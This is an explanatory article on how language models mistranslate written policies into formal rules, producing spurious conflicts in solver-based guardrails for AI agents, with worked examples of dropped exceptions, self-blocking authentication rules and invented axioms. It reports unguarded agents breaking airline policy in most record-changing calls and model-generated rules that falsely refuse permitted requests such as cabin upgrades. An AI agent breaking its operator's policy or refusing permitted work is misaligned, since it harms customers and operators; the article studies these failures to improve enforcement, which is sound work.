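# Spurious norm conflicts caused by language-model mistranslation of rules

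## Written rules, formal rules and the verdict that no plan is allowed

A spurious norm conflict is a contradiction that a computer finds in the formal version of some rules even though the written rules are compatible. The problem comes up mostly with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a booking system or a customer database. Companies give these agents written rules, usually called a policy, but a model that only has the policy in its instructions often breaks it. In a simulation of airline customer service, *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that 66.3% of an unguarded agent's calls that changed the airline's records broke the policy. The figure was 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the clause about asking the customer for confirmation.

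A common remedy is to use a solver instead of the language model to do the checking. Each norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action under stated conditions. Someone first translates it into a logical formula or an executable rule, which is called a formalization. The solver, a program, then compares the agent's intended actions with the formulas. It returns "satisfiable" and an example if a set of formulas can all be true together, and "unsatisfiable" if they cannot.

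A language model usually also translates the written rules into formal ones. If it makes one rule stricter than the written version, the solver may find no permitted plan for a task that the written rules allow. Whoever runs the agent then sees an apparent conflict between rules and may relax one of them, which is a mistake if only the translation was wrong.

### From the policy to the verdict

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of this pipeline that checks whole plans before the agent acts. A language model reads the policy document and the tool descriptions, then writes a contract for each tool and a set of formulas that constrain the sequence of calls. Each contract states what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. One airline rule requires the agent to check, before cancelling a reservation, that the customer has not already flown.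 The corresponding formula requires that, for every call c that cancels a reservation, an earlier call c′ checks the same reservation and finds no flight flown. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the formulas and add missing ones.

When a request arrives, the agent writes a plan, a kind of branching flowchart, and the program verifier Dafny tries to prove that every path through it obeys every formula. If the proof fails, the agent gets a diagnosis and another try, up to a fixed limit. If no plan passes within that limit, Soteria runs the best partly verified plan and blocks forbidden calls as they come. He and colleagues ran 207 tasks without any breach of a formal rule, and their agents finished on average 1.7 times as many tasks as agents under the best rival method. The agents obeyed the formulas, but they obeyed the airline's policy only as far as the formulas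 match it.

Other systems check one tool call at a time. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, put the solver Z3 between the agent and its tools. A language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation, the system adds them and the proposed call to the formal policy, and Z3 checks whether they can all be true together. If they can't, the system blocks the call and prompts the agent for a new plan, at most three times. Since the facts also come from a language model, a misread date can block a permitted call just as a wrong formula can.

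In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write the rules in Datalog, a database query language. An engine combines the rules with facts about earlier events and derives "allow" or "deny" for each proposed action. If it derives both, the action is denied. They state that their guarantees assume the formal policy matches what the user intended.

A task is infeasible when no plan can reach the goal from the given starting facts while obeying every formal rule. A blocked call or a rejected plan doesn't establish this, since another plan may work. A planner can check feasibility with a solver by fixing a maximum number of steps and combining the starting facts, a description of what each action needs and does, the goal, and the rules. If the solver finds values that satisfy all of these together, the values give a plan by specifying which action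 happens at which step. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no plan exists within that number of steps. When a gate checks calls one at a time, the system may never test whether any plan exists, and the agent just gets one refusal after another.

### When rules conflict

Infeasibility alone does not show that rules are in conflict. An agent with no tool for sending mail cannot mail a record, even if no rule forbids it. There is a conflict when the starting facts F, the available actions and their effects A, and the goal G are satisfiable together but become unsatisfiable when the norms N are added. The conflict may be between two norms or between a norm and the goal. In both cases it depends on F, A, G and N together, so a different fact, an extra tool or a more modest goal can remove it without changing any norm.

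Checking the norms on their own is a much weaker test. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) used a language model and a solver to audit the safety requirements of a dialysis machine. They call a set of requirements globally consistent if they can all be true together with the background facts. But most safety requirements have the form "if P, then Q", which is true whenever P is false. A set of conditional rules can therefore pass just because the solver found a situation in which none of them applies.

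Philosophers have found the same problem with moral rules. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, Ruth Marcus proposed in 1980 calling rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. Rules that meet this standard can still conflict in the actual world.

Engineers who write software requirements call one kind of conflict between goals divergence. *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) uses a definition in which goals diverge, given known facts about the domain, if they have a boundary condition. A boundary condition describes circumstances in which the goals cannot all hold, although they could if any one of them were absent, and it must be more than the negation of the goals. In the paper's example, a mine pump must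 be on at the next step if the water is high, □(hw → ○po), and off at the next step if there is methane, □(m → ○¬po), where □ means "always" and ○ "at the next step". The two formulas are compatible unless high water and methane occur together.

### Three rules about customer records

Suppose a company gives an agent the rules below. A legal hold is an instruction to freeze records that may be needed in a court case. The formulas describe one record of one customer, with days numbered from 0.

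| | Written rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Customer records must not leave the company unless the customer asks for a copy. | ∀t (leave(t) → ∃s (s ≤ t ∧ ask(s))) |
| R2 | If the customer asks, the company must send a copy within thirty days. | ∀s (ask(s) → ∃t (s ≤ t ≤ s + 30 ∧ send(t))) |
| R3 | The company must not copy records under legal hold to anyone. | ∀t (hold(t) → ¬copy(t)) |

The solver also needs a background fact that is too obvious to appear in a policy document: sending a copy makes a copy and takes the record out of the company, ∀t (send(t) → leave(t) ∧ copy(t)).

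Suppose the customer asks on day 0, there is no legal hold, and the agent's goal is to answer the request. The formulas are satisfiable, and one plan is to send the copy on day 3. Suppose instead that the model dropped the exception when it translated R1 and wrote ∀t ¬leave(t), which means that records never leave the company. R2 still requires the company to send a copy on some day from 0 to 30. By the background fact, the record leaves the company on that day, which the mistranslated R1 forbids, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". Restoring the exception removes the contradiction. The conflict between R1 and R2 was therefore spurious, meaning that the infeasibility disappears when the translation is faithful.

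The solver also returns "unsatisfiable" with the correct formulas if a legal hold covers the record from day 0 to day 30. R2 requires the company to send a copy within that period, sending makes a copy, and R3 rules out copying on every one of those days. A better translation would not help here, because the English rules themselves conflict when the hold covers the whole period. If the hold ends on day 20, the company can send the copy on day 21 and obey all three rules.

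The verdict is the same in both cases, but only one of them calls for a change to a formula. Testing the rules for consistency before deployment would not have helped either, because R1, R2 and R3 are all true in a world where no customer ever asks for anything, whether R1 is translated correctly or not.

Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, notes that for timetables, seating plans and similar puzzles, a solver returns the same bare verdict of "no solution" whether the model has faithfully translated an insoluble problem or added an invented constraint to a solvable one. In one test case, a duty roster for six workers over five days, the first formal version had no solution because the model had made the staffing requirement for the last day stricter than the text. Correcting that one constraint allowed the solver to produce a valid roster.

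Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGuard*, got both kinds of failure from nearly identical sentences. They asked a small model to translate three requirements that contradict each other: "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made". The correct translation was unsatisfiable. When they reworded "requests will not be granted" as "no request shall be granted", the model produced a formula on which nobody ever makes a request. The set was again unsatisfiable, so the verdict of conflict was still correct, but it now rested on a clash between this wrong formula and the requirement that some request occur.

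### Where conflicts come from

A translation error, such as the lost exception in R1, produces a spurious conflict. The remedy is repair, which means changing the formula to match the written rule.

Ambiguous text, by contrast, may have no single faithful translation. Suppose the legal hold ends on day 35. R2 and R3 conflict if "thirty days" means calendar days, but not if it means working days, which would give the company until about day 42. Both readings are reasonable, so the conflict is reading-dependent. To look for this kind of ambiguity, Hall and Eiers had a model translate each of 64 dialysis requirements five times and used a solver to check whether the translations were equivalent. For 12 requirements, they were not. One of these gave a temperature range, and its translations differed over whether the range included its endpoints, 33°C and 40°C. All 12 settled on a single meaning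 after the model rewrote the English more precisely. Such differences need not cause a conflict, and the complete set of dialysis requirements was consistent.

R2 and R3 conflict on any reading if the hold lasts long enough, but the kind of conflict depends on what the rule writers wanted. They may not have thought of a customer who asks during a legal hold. If they would add "unless the record is under legal hold" to R2 once someone showed them the case, it is a drafting conflict. But if a privacy law requires R2, a court order requires R3, and the company means both, the conflict is genuine, because it remains even though the translation is faithful and the rules express what their writers meant. The formulas are identical in the two cases, so logic can't distinguish them, and someone has to ask the rule writers what they intended.

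The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a genuine conflict. A criminal defence lawyer must keep a client's disclosures confidential and must also be candid with the court, even when the client lies under oath. Both duties are deliberate, and they would be compatible if clients never committed perjury. The encyclopedia also distinguishes conflicts in which one duty overrides the other from true dilemmas, in which neither does. If the company has ranked court orders above customer requests, an agent's planner can apply that ranking. Without a ranking, a person should choose between R2 and R3.

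### Why to expect translation errors

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. In linear temporal logic, which supplies "always" and "at the next step" in the mine example, leading models write well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time, but the formulas have the intended meaning in 44.4% to 86.1% of cases, depending on how the system handles ambiguous sentences. The gap is wider in PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. GPT-4o's descriptions were valid 96.1% of the time but correct only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model was correct 34.2% of the time.

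The exact numbers deserve little weight. The PDDL figures come from one benchmark and old models, and they concern planning problems rather than norms. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence "Very Low", the lowest rating on their scale. The range for temporal logic is based on 36 sentences from a benchmark labelled "hard" and on Codex, a model from 2021. Not every miss on those sentences is a real mistake, since Andresel and colleagues scored their own system at 50.0% when they counted only the experts' reading and at 63.9% when they accepted any plausible reading.

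It is easier to believe that the gap exists, because it has a simple cause. A parser rejects a malformed formula at once, and the model tries again, but no comparable check rejects a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the natural standard for a faithful translation, which is that the text and formula must agree on what is authorized in every state the system can reach. It adds that nobody can check this directly, because the text is ambiguous. The pipeline in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) also checks form and meaning separately. Deterministic checks look for bad syntax, contradictions and rules that can never apply, while another language model judges whether a rule means what the instructions mean.

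Newer models do better. Sarkar found that an open model with 31 billion parameters translated six of seven types of puzzle without trouble but failed on duty rosters, which require counting across the whole schedule. Hall and Eiers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate all 64 dialysis requirements into logic, back into English and into logic again, and every one remained equivalent to its starting version. This is encouraging, but the method would not detect a misreading that persisted through translation in both directions.

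A single mistranslated rule is enough to make a task infeasible, so even a low error rate per rule matters. If a model translates 98% of rules correctly and its errors are independent, a policy of fifty rules has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of containing at least one error.

Only some of these errors can cause a false conflict. An over-lenient translation, in which the formal rule allows something the written rule excludes, makes the formulas easier to satisfy, so it can hide a conflict but never create one. Winston and colleagues mostly met errors of this type. One formal policy, for example, permitted cancellations within 24 hours of booking but did not forbid later ones. A false conflict requires an over-strict translation, which excludes something the written rule allows. These also occur in practice. Yu and colleagues had to repair or reject 37% of the rules that a model extracted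 from an airline policy and 13% of those from a retail policy, because the rules could not work as extracted. One came from the clause "authenticate the user before any action", which the model had turned into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools used for authentication.

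## Rules translated too broadly

The authentication rule that blocked its own lookup tools was over-strict because the model applied a roughly correct requirement to too many actions. A formal rule can also restrict lookups when the text restricts only changes, apply to every tool, depend on a condition that nothing in the domain can satisfy, or add a requirement that the text never states. A program can catch many of these mistakes by comparing the rule with a list of the agent's tools. Added requirements are harder to catch because the tool list usually doesn't reveal them.

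### A rule that blocks its own remedy

The written clause comes from the retail policy of τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. It tells the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation by finding their user ID with an email address or a name and zip code. Yu and colleagues gave the policy to Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a company's own machines. The model's rule wrongly blocked the lookup tools `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, which are the only tools that authenticate users.

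To see why this is fatal, number the agent's steps from 0. Let act(t) mean that the agent calls some tool at step t, and auth(t) that it calls one of the two lookups. The extracted rule is

∀t (act(t) → ∃s (s < t ∧ auth(s)))

and the solver also needs the background fact that authenticating is itself an action, ∀t (auth(t) → act(t)). Suppose the agent acts at all, and let t be the first step at which it does. The rule requires an authentication at some earlier step, but that would be an action before the first action. The agent can therefore obey only by never calling a tool. The formula is satisfiable on its own, so a consistency check would pass it, yet every task that needs a tool is infeasible.

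The repair exempts authentication from the rule:

∀t (act(t) ∧ ¬auth(t) → ∃s (s < t ∧ auth(s)))

A human reader makes this exemption without noticing. Here the text names the two ways of authenticating, so there is little doubt about how to translate it faithfully.

### Checking a rule against the list of tools

Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, finds such mistakes without a solver and without rereading the policy text, because its rules have a restricted form. Each rule has a condition π, a set T of tools that it blocks, and the policy sentence it came from. Some rules block their tools while the condition holds, and others block them until it holds. The model must pick the condition from a fixed vocabulary, which has 34 entries for three customer-service domains.

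People prepare two tables for this vocabulary. Enable[π] lists the tools that can lift the block, and Reads[π] lists the arguments that the program needs in order to evaluate the condition. The checks also use the set S of all tools in the domain, the subset W of tools that change data, and the parameters P_t of each tool t. The program takes each candidate rule through these steps:

1. It rejects the rule if the condition is not in the vocabulary.
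2. It rejects the rule if some tool would have to lift the block but the domain has no such tool, that is, if Enable[π] ≠ ∅ and Enable[π] ∩ S = ∅. This catches a rule that requires authentication in a domain without any authentication tool.
3. It keeps only tools that exist, T ← T ∩ S. A rule written for "every tool" survives only if its condition is a global one, such as whether the user is authenticated.
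4. If the condition is the user's confirmation, it keeps only tools that change data, T ← T ∩ W.
5. It removes each tool that lacks the arguments the condition depends on, meaning each t with Reads[π] ≠ ∅ and Reads[π] ∩ P_t = ∅.
6. It removes the tools that lift the block, T ← T \ Enable[π].
7. It rejects the rule if no tools are left.

Step 6 repairs the authentication rule by subtracting Enable[π] from T, which removes only the two lookup tools. The rule that NOMOS finally enforced covers ten tools, including those that cancel, return and exchange orders.

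The subtraction is only as accurate as the table. If someone had listed the email lookup in Enable but forgotten the lookup by name and zip code, the second lookup would have stayed blocked. A customer who couldn't supply the right email address would then have had no way to gain access.

### What the checks found

Yu and colleagues ran the model five times over each policy, which gave 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer. They had to repair or reject 29 of the airline rules (37%) and 7 of the retailer rules (13%). The table lists these by type of defect.

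| Defect | Airline | Retail | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would lift the block | 0 | 4 | Remove those tools |
| Requires confirmation for lookups | 5 | 0 | Keep only tools that change data |
| Depends on an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 | Remove the tool |
| Requires a condition no tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 | Reject |
| Covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 | Reject |
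| **All structural defects** | **29 of 79** | **7 of 53** | |
| Names a tool that does not exist | 0 | 0 | Reject |

The last row shows that the model never invented a tool, so a check for invented names would not have flagged any of these rules.

Some of these defects do less harm than others. The airline policy requires the user's confirmation before any action that updates the booking database, but the model also required it for eight tools that only look things up or calculate. A customer who asked about a flight's status would have had to approve the lookup first. The extra step is a nuisance, but the task is still feasible because the customer can agree to it.

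A condition on an argument that the tool lacks is worse, because the program can never evaluate it and always blocks the tool. The retail policy tells the agent to collect all items into a list before a call that changes them. The model applied this rule to the tools that change an order's address and payment method, neither of which takes a list of items. These conditions, the self-blocking rules and the conditions that no tool can satisfy together account for 13 of the airline defects and 5 of the retail ones.

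These are counts of candidates, and the five runs produced many of the same ones. After the checks, NOMOS merged 42 airline and 45 retail candidates as duplicates and dropped a few that appeared in too few runs, leaving 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. The table can therefore include the same misreading several times, so the percentages are not error rates per written rule.

A second experiment by Yu and colleagues gives a better idea of what would have gone into use. They froze a new pool of 69 airline and 46 retail candidates and switched the checks off. Of the rules that came out, 8 of the 14 for airlines and 3 of the 5 for retail could not function. With all checks on, no such rules came out in either domain. However, the grader looked for the same three faults as the checks (a self-blocking rule, an unsatisfiable condition, or a missing argument), so this result is not evidence that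 the surviving rules were faithful.

A stronger model made fewer kinds of mistake but still made some. When Yu and colleagues repeated the airline extraction with a frontier model, six of its 91 candidates depended on an argument that the tool did not take. Five of these attached an insurance clause to the tool for changing baggage. Gemma had also attached that clause to the wrong tool five times, but to the one for changing flights. The frontier model also produced an authentication rule for all 14 airline tools. The airline has no authentication tool, so this rule would have blocked every call the agent made. NOMOS removed it while loading the finished rules, when it repeats most of the checks.

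Removing an over-strict translation can make the rules too lenient. NOMOS discarded 24 of the 29 defective airline candidates and repaired only 5. If no other candidate contains a discarded candidate's clause, that clause goes unenforced.

### Rules that deadlock only together

NOMOS applies step 6 to one rule at a time, so two rules can both pass and still make a task infeasible. Suppose a company requires its agent to verify a customer's identity before opening the customer's file, and the agent verifies identity by comparing the customer's answers with the file. A model might produce these two rules:

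- `open_file` is blocked until the agent has called `verify_identity`.
- `verify_identity` is blocked until the agent has called `open_file`.

Neither rule blocks the tool that would lift its own block, so the subtraction removes nothing, but neither tool can run first. Yu and colleagues confirmed this gap by building a similar pair of rules from their own vocabulary. NOMOS loaded the pair without reporting a problem.

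A check on the whole set of rules would close this gap. Leave aside rules whose condition no tool can change, and start with an empty set R of tools that the agent can reach. Then add tools repeatedly:

R ← R ∪ {t : for every rule r that blocks t, Enable[π_r] ∩ R ≠ ∅}

The first round adds to R every tool that no rule blocks, the second adds tools that depend only on those, and so on. Any tool still outside R when the set stops growing can never run. In the example, neither tool ever enters R. A solver that searches for a complete plan would find the same deadlock, since it considers all the rules at once. Neither method shows which of the two rules is wrong. Perhaps the policy only meant that the agent must verify identity before *changing* the file.

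NOMOS compares rules with each other only to find tools for which two rules require incompatible states. The retail policy allows action on pending or delivered orders, and the model turned this into a rule that blocks four tools unless the order is pending. Another rule blocks exchanges and returns unless the order is delivered. If the first rule had also covered exchanges, no order could have met both requirements.

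When NOMOS finds a clash like this while loading a rule file, it exempts the tool from both rules. That ends the deadlock, but it also discards whichever restriction was correct. In this case, the agent could then exchange an order that had never arrived. Checking each rule against the sentence it was translated from would have shown which one to repair.

### Rules that pass the checks and still cover too much

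A rule can fit the tool list and still forbid something the policy permits. Gemma translated the airline policy's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` for every basic economy booking. The condition is in the vocabulary, and the tool exists and takes the reservation number that the condition needs. But the agent also uses this tool to change a passenger's cabin, which another clause allows for basic economy passengers if they keep their flights. The rule therefore creates a spurious conflict with the goal of a customer who wants only an upgrade.

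In a sample of recorded conversations, the rule blocked 15 calls, all attempts to change only the cabin. Yu and colleagues classed four as false refusals, and a language model used as a judge flagged the other eleven for reasons such as how the agent had presented the price.

The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used as their reference contain the same mistake. They block the same tool under the same condition, so comparing the model's rules with an expert's could not have exposed the error. Ten of the 234 airline violations behind the 66.3% figure for the unguarded agent were cabin changes that broke no other rule in the set. Without them, the figure would be 63.5%.

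Checks for contradictions miss the same errors. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* reports that generated rules for a medical-records agent blocked between 94% and 100% of the recorded runs in which the agent tried to change a record during an ordinary task. This doesn't prove that the rules were too broad, because the benchmark had no safety policy of its own to compare them with. The two rules that were triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change, and the agents may never have done either. The paper uses the block rate to measure how much of the policy the rules cover, and doesn't test whether an agent could still finish its work under them. It warns that developers tend to switch off protections that are too restrictive to work with.

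To detect rules that are too strict, a system needs some statement of what they must allow. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) adds such statements when translating access-control policies. It sets "ceilings", which limit what a policy may allow, and "floors", which are requests the policy must allow. For example, if the written policy lets band members download tracks that are not under embargo, a generated rule that refuses such a download fails a floor. With these checks, 178 of 200 generated policies were equivalent to a reference policy, compared with 132 when the same model wrote them directly. However, a model also derives the floors from the text, and a person or another model approves its interpretation piece by piece. Any misinterpretation the reviewer misses becomes part of the test.

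AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a commercial service with a similar aim in its documentation. The service turns plain-English rules for agents into formal ones and flags those that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Yu and colleagues instead replay their rules over recorded conversations that ended well.

### Requirements that the text never states

Suppose a model translates the three rules about customer records correctly but adds a fourth, that a manager must approve every copy before the company sends it. Many companies require this, but this one's policy doesn't. If the agent can't ask a manager, it can't answer any request for a copy, and the solver reports a conflict even though every formula taken from the text is right.

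A ban on unstated formulas would be too strict, because the solver needed the background fact about sending a copy, which is also missing from the policy. That fact describes what an action does, whereas the approval rule excludes actions that the text leaves open. In legal writing, these two kinds of formula can be hard to tell apart.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this problem in confidentiality agreements. They paired contract passages with statements and asked whether each passage entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither. When they relabelled 400 pairs by strict logic, 71 moved from "entailed" to "neutral". Many labels changed because the inference relied on something the contract does not say. Two annotators agreed on only 81% of the pairs, and most of their disagreements were about whether the passage gave the statement enough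 support.

Five language models translated pairs of passages and statements into logic for the solver Z3. One passage, which obliged either party to return all materials on request, was paired with the statement that the recipient could keep some confidential information afterwards. The formal version added axioms about permissions, duties to return material and obligations that outlast the agreement. None of these axioms had any basis in the passage. Other translations included invented assumptions about harm.

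The paper doesn't report how often the models invented axioms, and its prompt partly encouraged them by asking for the assumptions that apply in a contract setting. It reports how often Z3 found a contradiction in a pair that the annotators had labelled neutral. This happened in none of the samples for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest and oldest of the five models. Roughly half of all samples were neutral, so the rates among neutral pairs alone would be about twice as high. Some of these false contradictions may have causes other than an invented axiom.

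The share of "invalid" outputs in the paper ranges from 0% for Claude to 28.7% for Llama. It counts both passages whose translation contradicted itself and passages whose code was missing or unreadable, so it is not a conflict rate.

Models also add unrequested constraints when they write programs for routing, scheduling and similar problems. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, had three models write programs for 100 such problems. In one, a buyer has to collect goods from several cities as cheaply as possible and may skip cities where there is nothing to buy. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required a tour through every city, apparently because the task resembled the travelling salesman problem. In another, GPT-5.3-Codex treated a fuel cost of 0 as "no road" when it meant a free move, so its program banned every free road.

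The paper's most common label for a wrong result is "UNSAT", which means that a correct reference model became unsatisfiable when the evaluators inserted the generated program's answer into it. It does not mean that the program found the problem unsolvable. The answer broke a real constraint, normally because the translation had lost a constraint or got one wrong. The authors examined 750 of the 837 UNSAT results from programs that used Google's OR-Tools solver and a plain prompt. They attributed 38% to constraints that the model had dropped, 36% to confusion about the output format, 16% to forcing a familiar template onto the problem, and 10% to misread special values such as the zero fuel cost.

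If an over-strict program excludes only some valid solutions, its answer is still valid, and the evaluators count it as correct, or as suboptimal if the extra constraint ruled out the best solution. If it excludes all of them, the program returns nothing, and the case goes into a "no solution" category that consists mostly of timeouts. The UNSAT counts therefore can't be used as a rate of false infeasibility, and the paper reports no other figure that can.

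The paper sometimes departs from its own definitions. It files the zero-fuel mistake under UNSAT, although banning free roads can only make a route longer or impossible. It does the same with its clearest example of a false infeasibility, a bus-scheduling problem where the goal is to cover all the work with the fewest shifts. The input included a lower bound on that number. GPT-5.3-Codex treated this bound as the answer and required the total to equal it. No schedule could satisfy the program when the true minimum was higher, and the share of instances solved correctly fell from 75% to 8.3%.

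That mistake was rare and appeared only when the researchers asked for an efficient program as well as a correct one. It affected 2 of 98 programs by GPT-5.3-Codex and none by the other two models. Unproved limits were more common under the same prompt. In a problem about printing templates, one such limit excluded the true optimum and cut the share of correct results from 100% to 43%. Programs with added limits or similar devices did slightly better than the plain versions when GPT-5.3-Codex wrote them, because its limits were usually valid. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote them, they did 6.7 percentage points worse on average.

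A prompt for translating norms doesn't need to ask for speed, and it can ask the model to list its assumptions separately from the rules. These changes would make overly broad translations less likely, but would not prevent all of them. The requirement to visit every city came from a prompt that asked only for a correct solver.

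## Exceptions dropped or attached to the wrong rule

A translation can also be too strict because it leaves out part of the written rule, commonly an exception. Rule writers often add "unless", "except" or "notwithstanding" because a different rule governs the exceptional case. If the translation drops the exception from the general rule, both rules apply to that case and contradict each other.

Let C be the condition of the general rule, T the exceptional circumstance and O the required action. If the text requires O in general but forbids it in the exceptional case, the faithful formulas are

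C ∧ ¬T → O
C ∧ T → ¬O

and no situation triggers both. Without the exception, the general rule becomes C → O, which contradicts the special rule whenever C and T are both true. This is what happened when the model dropped "unless the customer asks for a copy" from the ban on records leaving the company.

Obligations and bans become stricter when they lose an exception. A permission that loses one becomes over-lenient.

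### Three errors in one policy

Suppose the company with the customer-records policy has resolved the clash between R2 and R3 by adding "unless the record is under legal hold" to R2. To keep the formulas short, ignore the days, consider a single request, and let one variable, send, stand both for copying the record and for its leaving the company:

- R1: ¬ask → ¬send
- R2: ask ∧ ¬hold → send
- R3: hold → ¬send

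The company can now obey all three rules in every case by sending a copy if and only if the customer has asked and there is no hold. The table shows what happens when a model translates R3 correctly but mishandles an exception in R1 or R2.

| Error | R1 | R2 | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ¬ask → ¬send | ask ∧ ¬hold → send | Never |
| Exception omitted | ¬send | ask ∧ ¬hold → send | Customer asks, no hold |
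| Exception attached to the wrong rule | ¬ask ∧ ¬hold → ¬send | ask → send | Customer asks, hold |
| Exception to an exception lost | ¬ask → ¬send | ask → send | Customer asks, hold |

A model can easily attach the exception to the wrong rule if the policy puts R1 and R2 in one sentence: "Records must not leave the company unless the customer asks for a copy, which the company must then send, except for records under legal hold." The last phrase limits the duty to send (R2). If the model attaches it to the ban (R1) instead, the company must send records under legal hold when a customer asks for them, and the ban no longer covers those records. The solver then reports a conflict between R2 and R3. If someone responds by suspending R3, the agent may send records under legal hold to anybody, even without a request.

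When the model omits the exception to the exception, the formulas are the same as before the company amended R2. The solver therefore reports a conflict that the company has removed from the text.

Losing an inner exception can also make a rule more lenient. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, give a formula for a longer chain, in which A is required unless B applies, C revokes B, and D overrides everything:

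¬((B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D) → A

Their example is an invented law on spacecraft crews. Crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), but not on orbital missions (C), and anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is always exempt (D). If the formula omits C, it is too lenient, because a 62-year-old could join an orbital mission without a licence. If it omits D, it is too strict, because it requires a licence even from people with 1,000 flight hours.

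Attaching D to the age exemption gives ¬(B ∧ (¬C ∨ D)) → A. This formula correctly exempts older veterans but wrongly requires a 25-year-old with 1,500 hours to have a licence. Simpson and colleagues saw this misreading when they asked models to apply the law without translating it. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 accepted the same person every time.

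Simpson and colleagues work for a company that makes a rule engine. Their results also show that such scores go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 got 10% of the spacecraft cases wrong in March and 1.5% in April, although the model name had not changed.

### Disputed attachments in real law

Sometimes the legal text is unclear about which part of a rule a condition applies to. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models formalize ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to find cases where two formalizations gave different results. One provision was Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans systems that infer people's race from biometric data. Its exception covers the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and also the categorizing of biometric data in law enforcement. It is unclear whether the data must be lawfully acquired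 in the second case too.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 exempted any use in law enforcement. Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 exempted it only if the data were lawfully acquired. The ninth model's formalization did not contain this choice. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argues for a narrower reading. If a planner's task were infeasible only because of this clause, the conflict would depend on how the clause is read, and correcting the formula would mean choosing a side in this legal dispute.

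In other cases the attachment is plainly wrong but causes no conflict. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn et al., 2026) describes an invented manufacturer that hires a health provider to examine its machine operators. An exception in EU data protection law allows the provider to process the medical data. The model attached that exception to the whole health programme, so its rule also allowed the manufacturer's personnel department to store and use details such as anxiety scores. The sample passed checks by four other models before human reviewers found the mistake. A solver would not have detected it either, because the rule was too lenient.

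### Explicit guards

The usual repair is to add a guard, a condition that switches off the general rule whenever the exception applies. *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires guards throughout NormBench, its benchmark for translating legal provisions. If T triggers an exception, the general rule's branch must contain ¬T and the exception's branch must contain T, so the two branches never apply together.

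"Unless" and "except" normally appear in the general rule, so a model that translates one sentence at a time at least has the exception in its input. "Notwithstanding" appears in the rule that prevails. If R1 read "Customer records must not leave the company" and R2 began "Notwithstanding R1", a model could translate R1 perfectly and still produce a false conflict. To avoid this, it has to go back and add the guard ¬ask to R1, even though R1 doesn't mention requests.

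A rule with several exceptions needs a guard that excludes all of them, ¬(T₁ ∨ … ∨ Tₖ). If two exceptions can apply at once and the text gives a separate result for that case, Chen and colleagues add a branch for the overlap. They rank one exception above another only if the text contains words such as "notwithstanding" or "shall prevail". Otherwise they mark the provision as ambiguous, to avoid adding a priority that the rule writers never chose.

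Some logics handle exceptions through priorities between rules, including the one in *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), but a solver that applies every rule at once needs the guards. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with formal rules extracted from a company document, work this way. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* therefore tells users to write overrides into the conditions. In its example, full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave only if they are not on probation:

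`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12) (not isOnProbation)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

A program can check that the guards match, meaning that if T appears in an exception branch, ¬T appears in the general one. But if the model left out the exception, neither branch contains T and the tree looks complete. Someone then has to check the original text, perhaps starting with a search for words like "unless".

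Prompting the model to keep exceptions may help. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* offers two prompts for rewriting a document as if-then rules before the translation. The longer one includes an instruction to preserve "unless" and "except when" clauses. The shorter one doesn't mention exceptions and calls for rules that are consistent with each other, which a model could achieve by dropping one side of a genuine conflict. AWS warns that models can lose exceptions during this rewriting and advises users to compare the result with the original.

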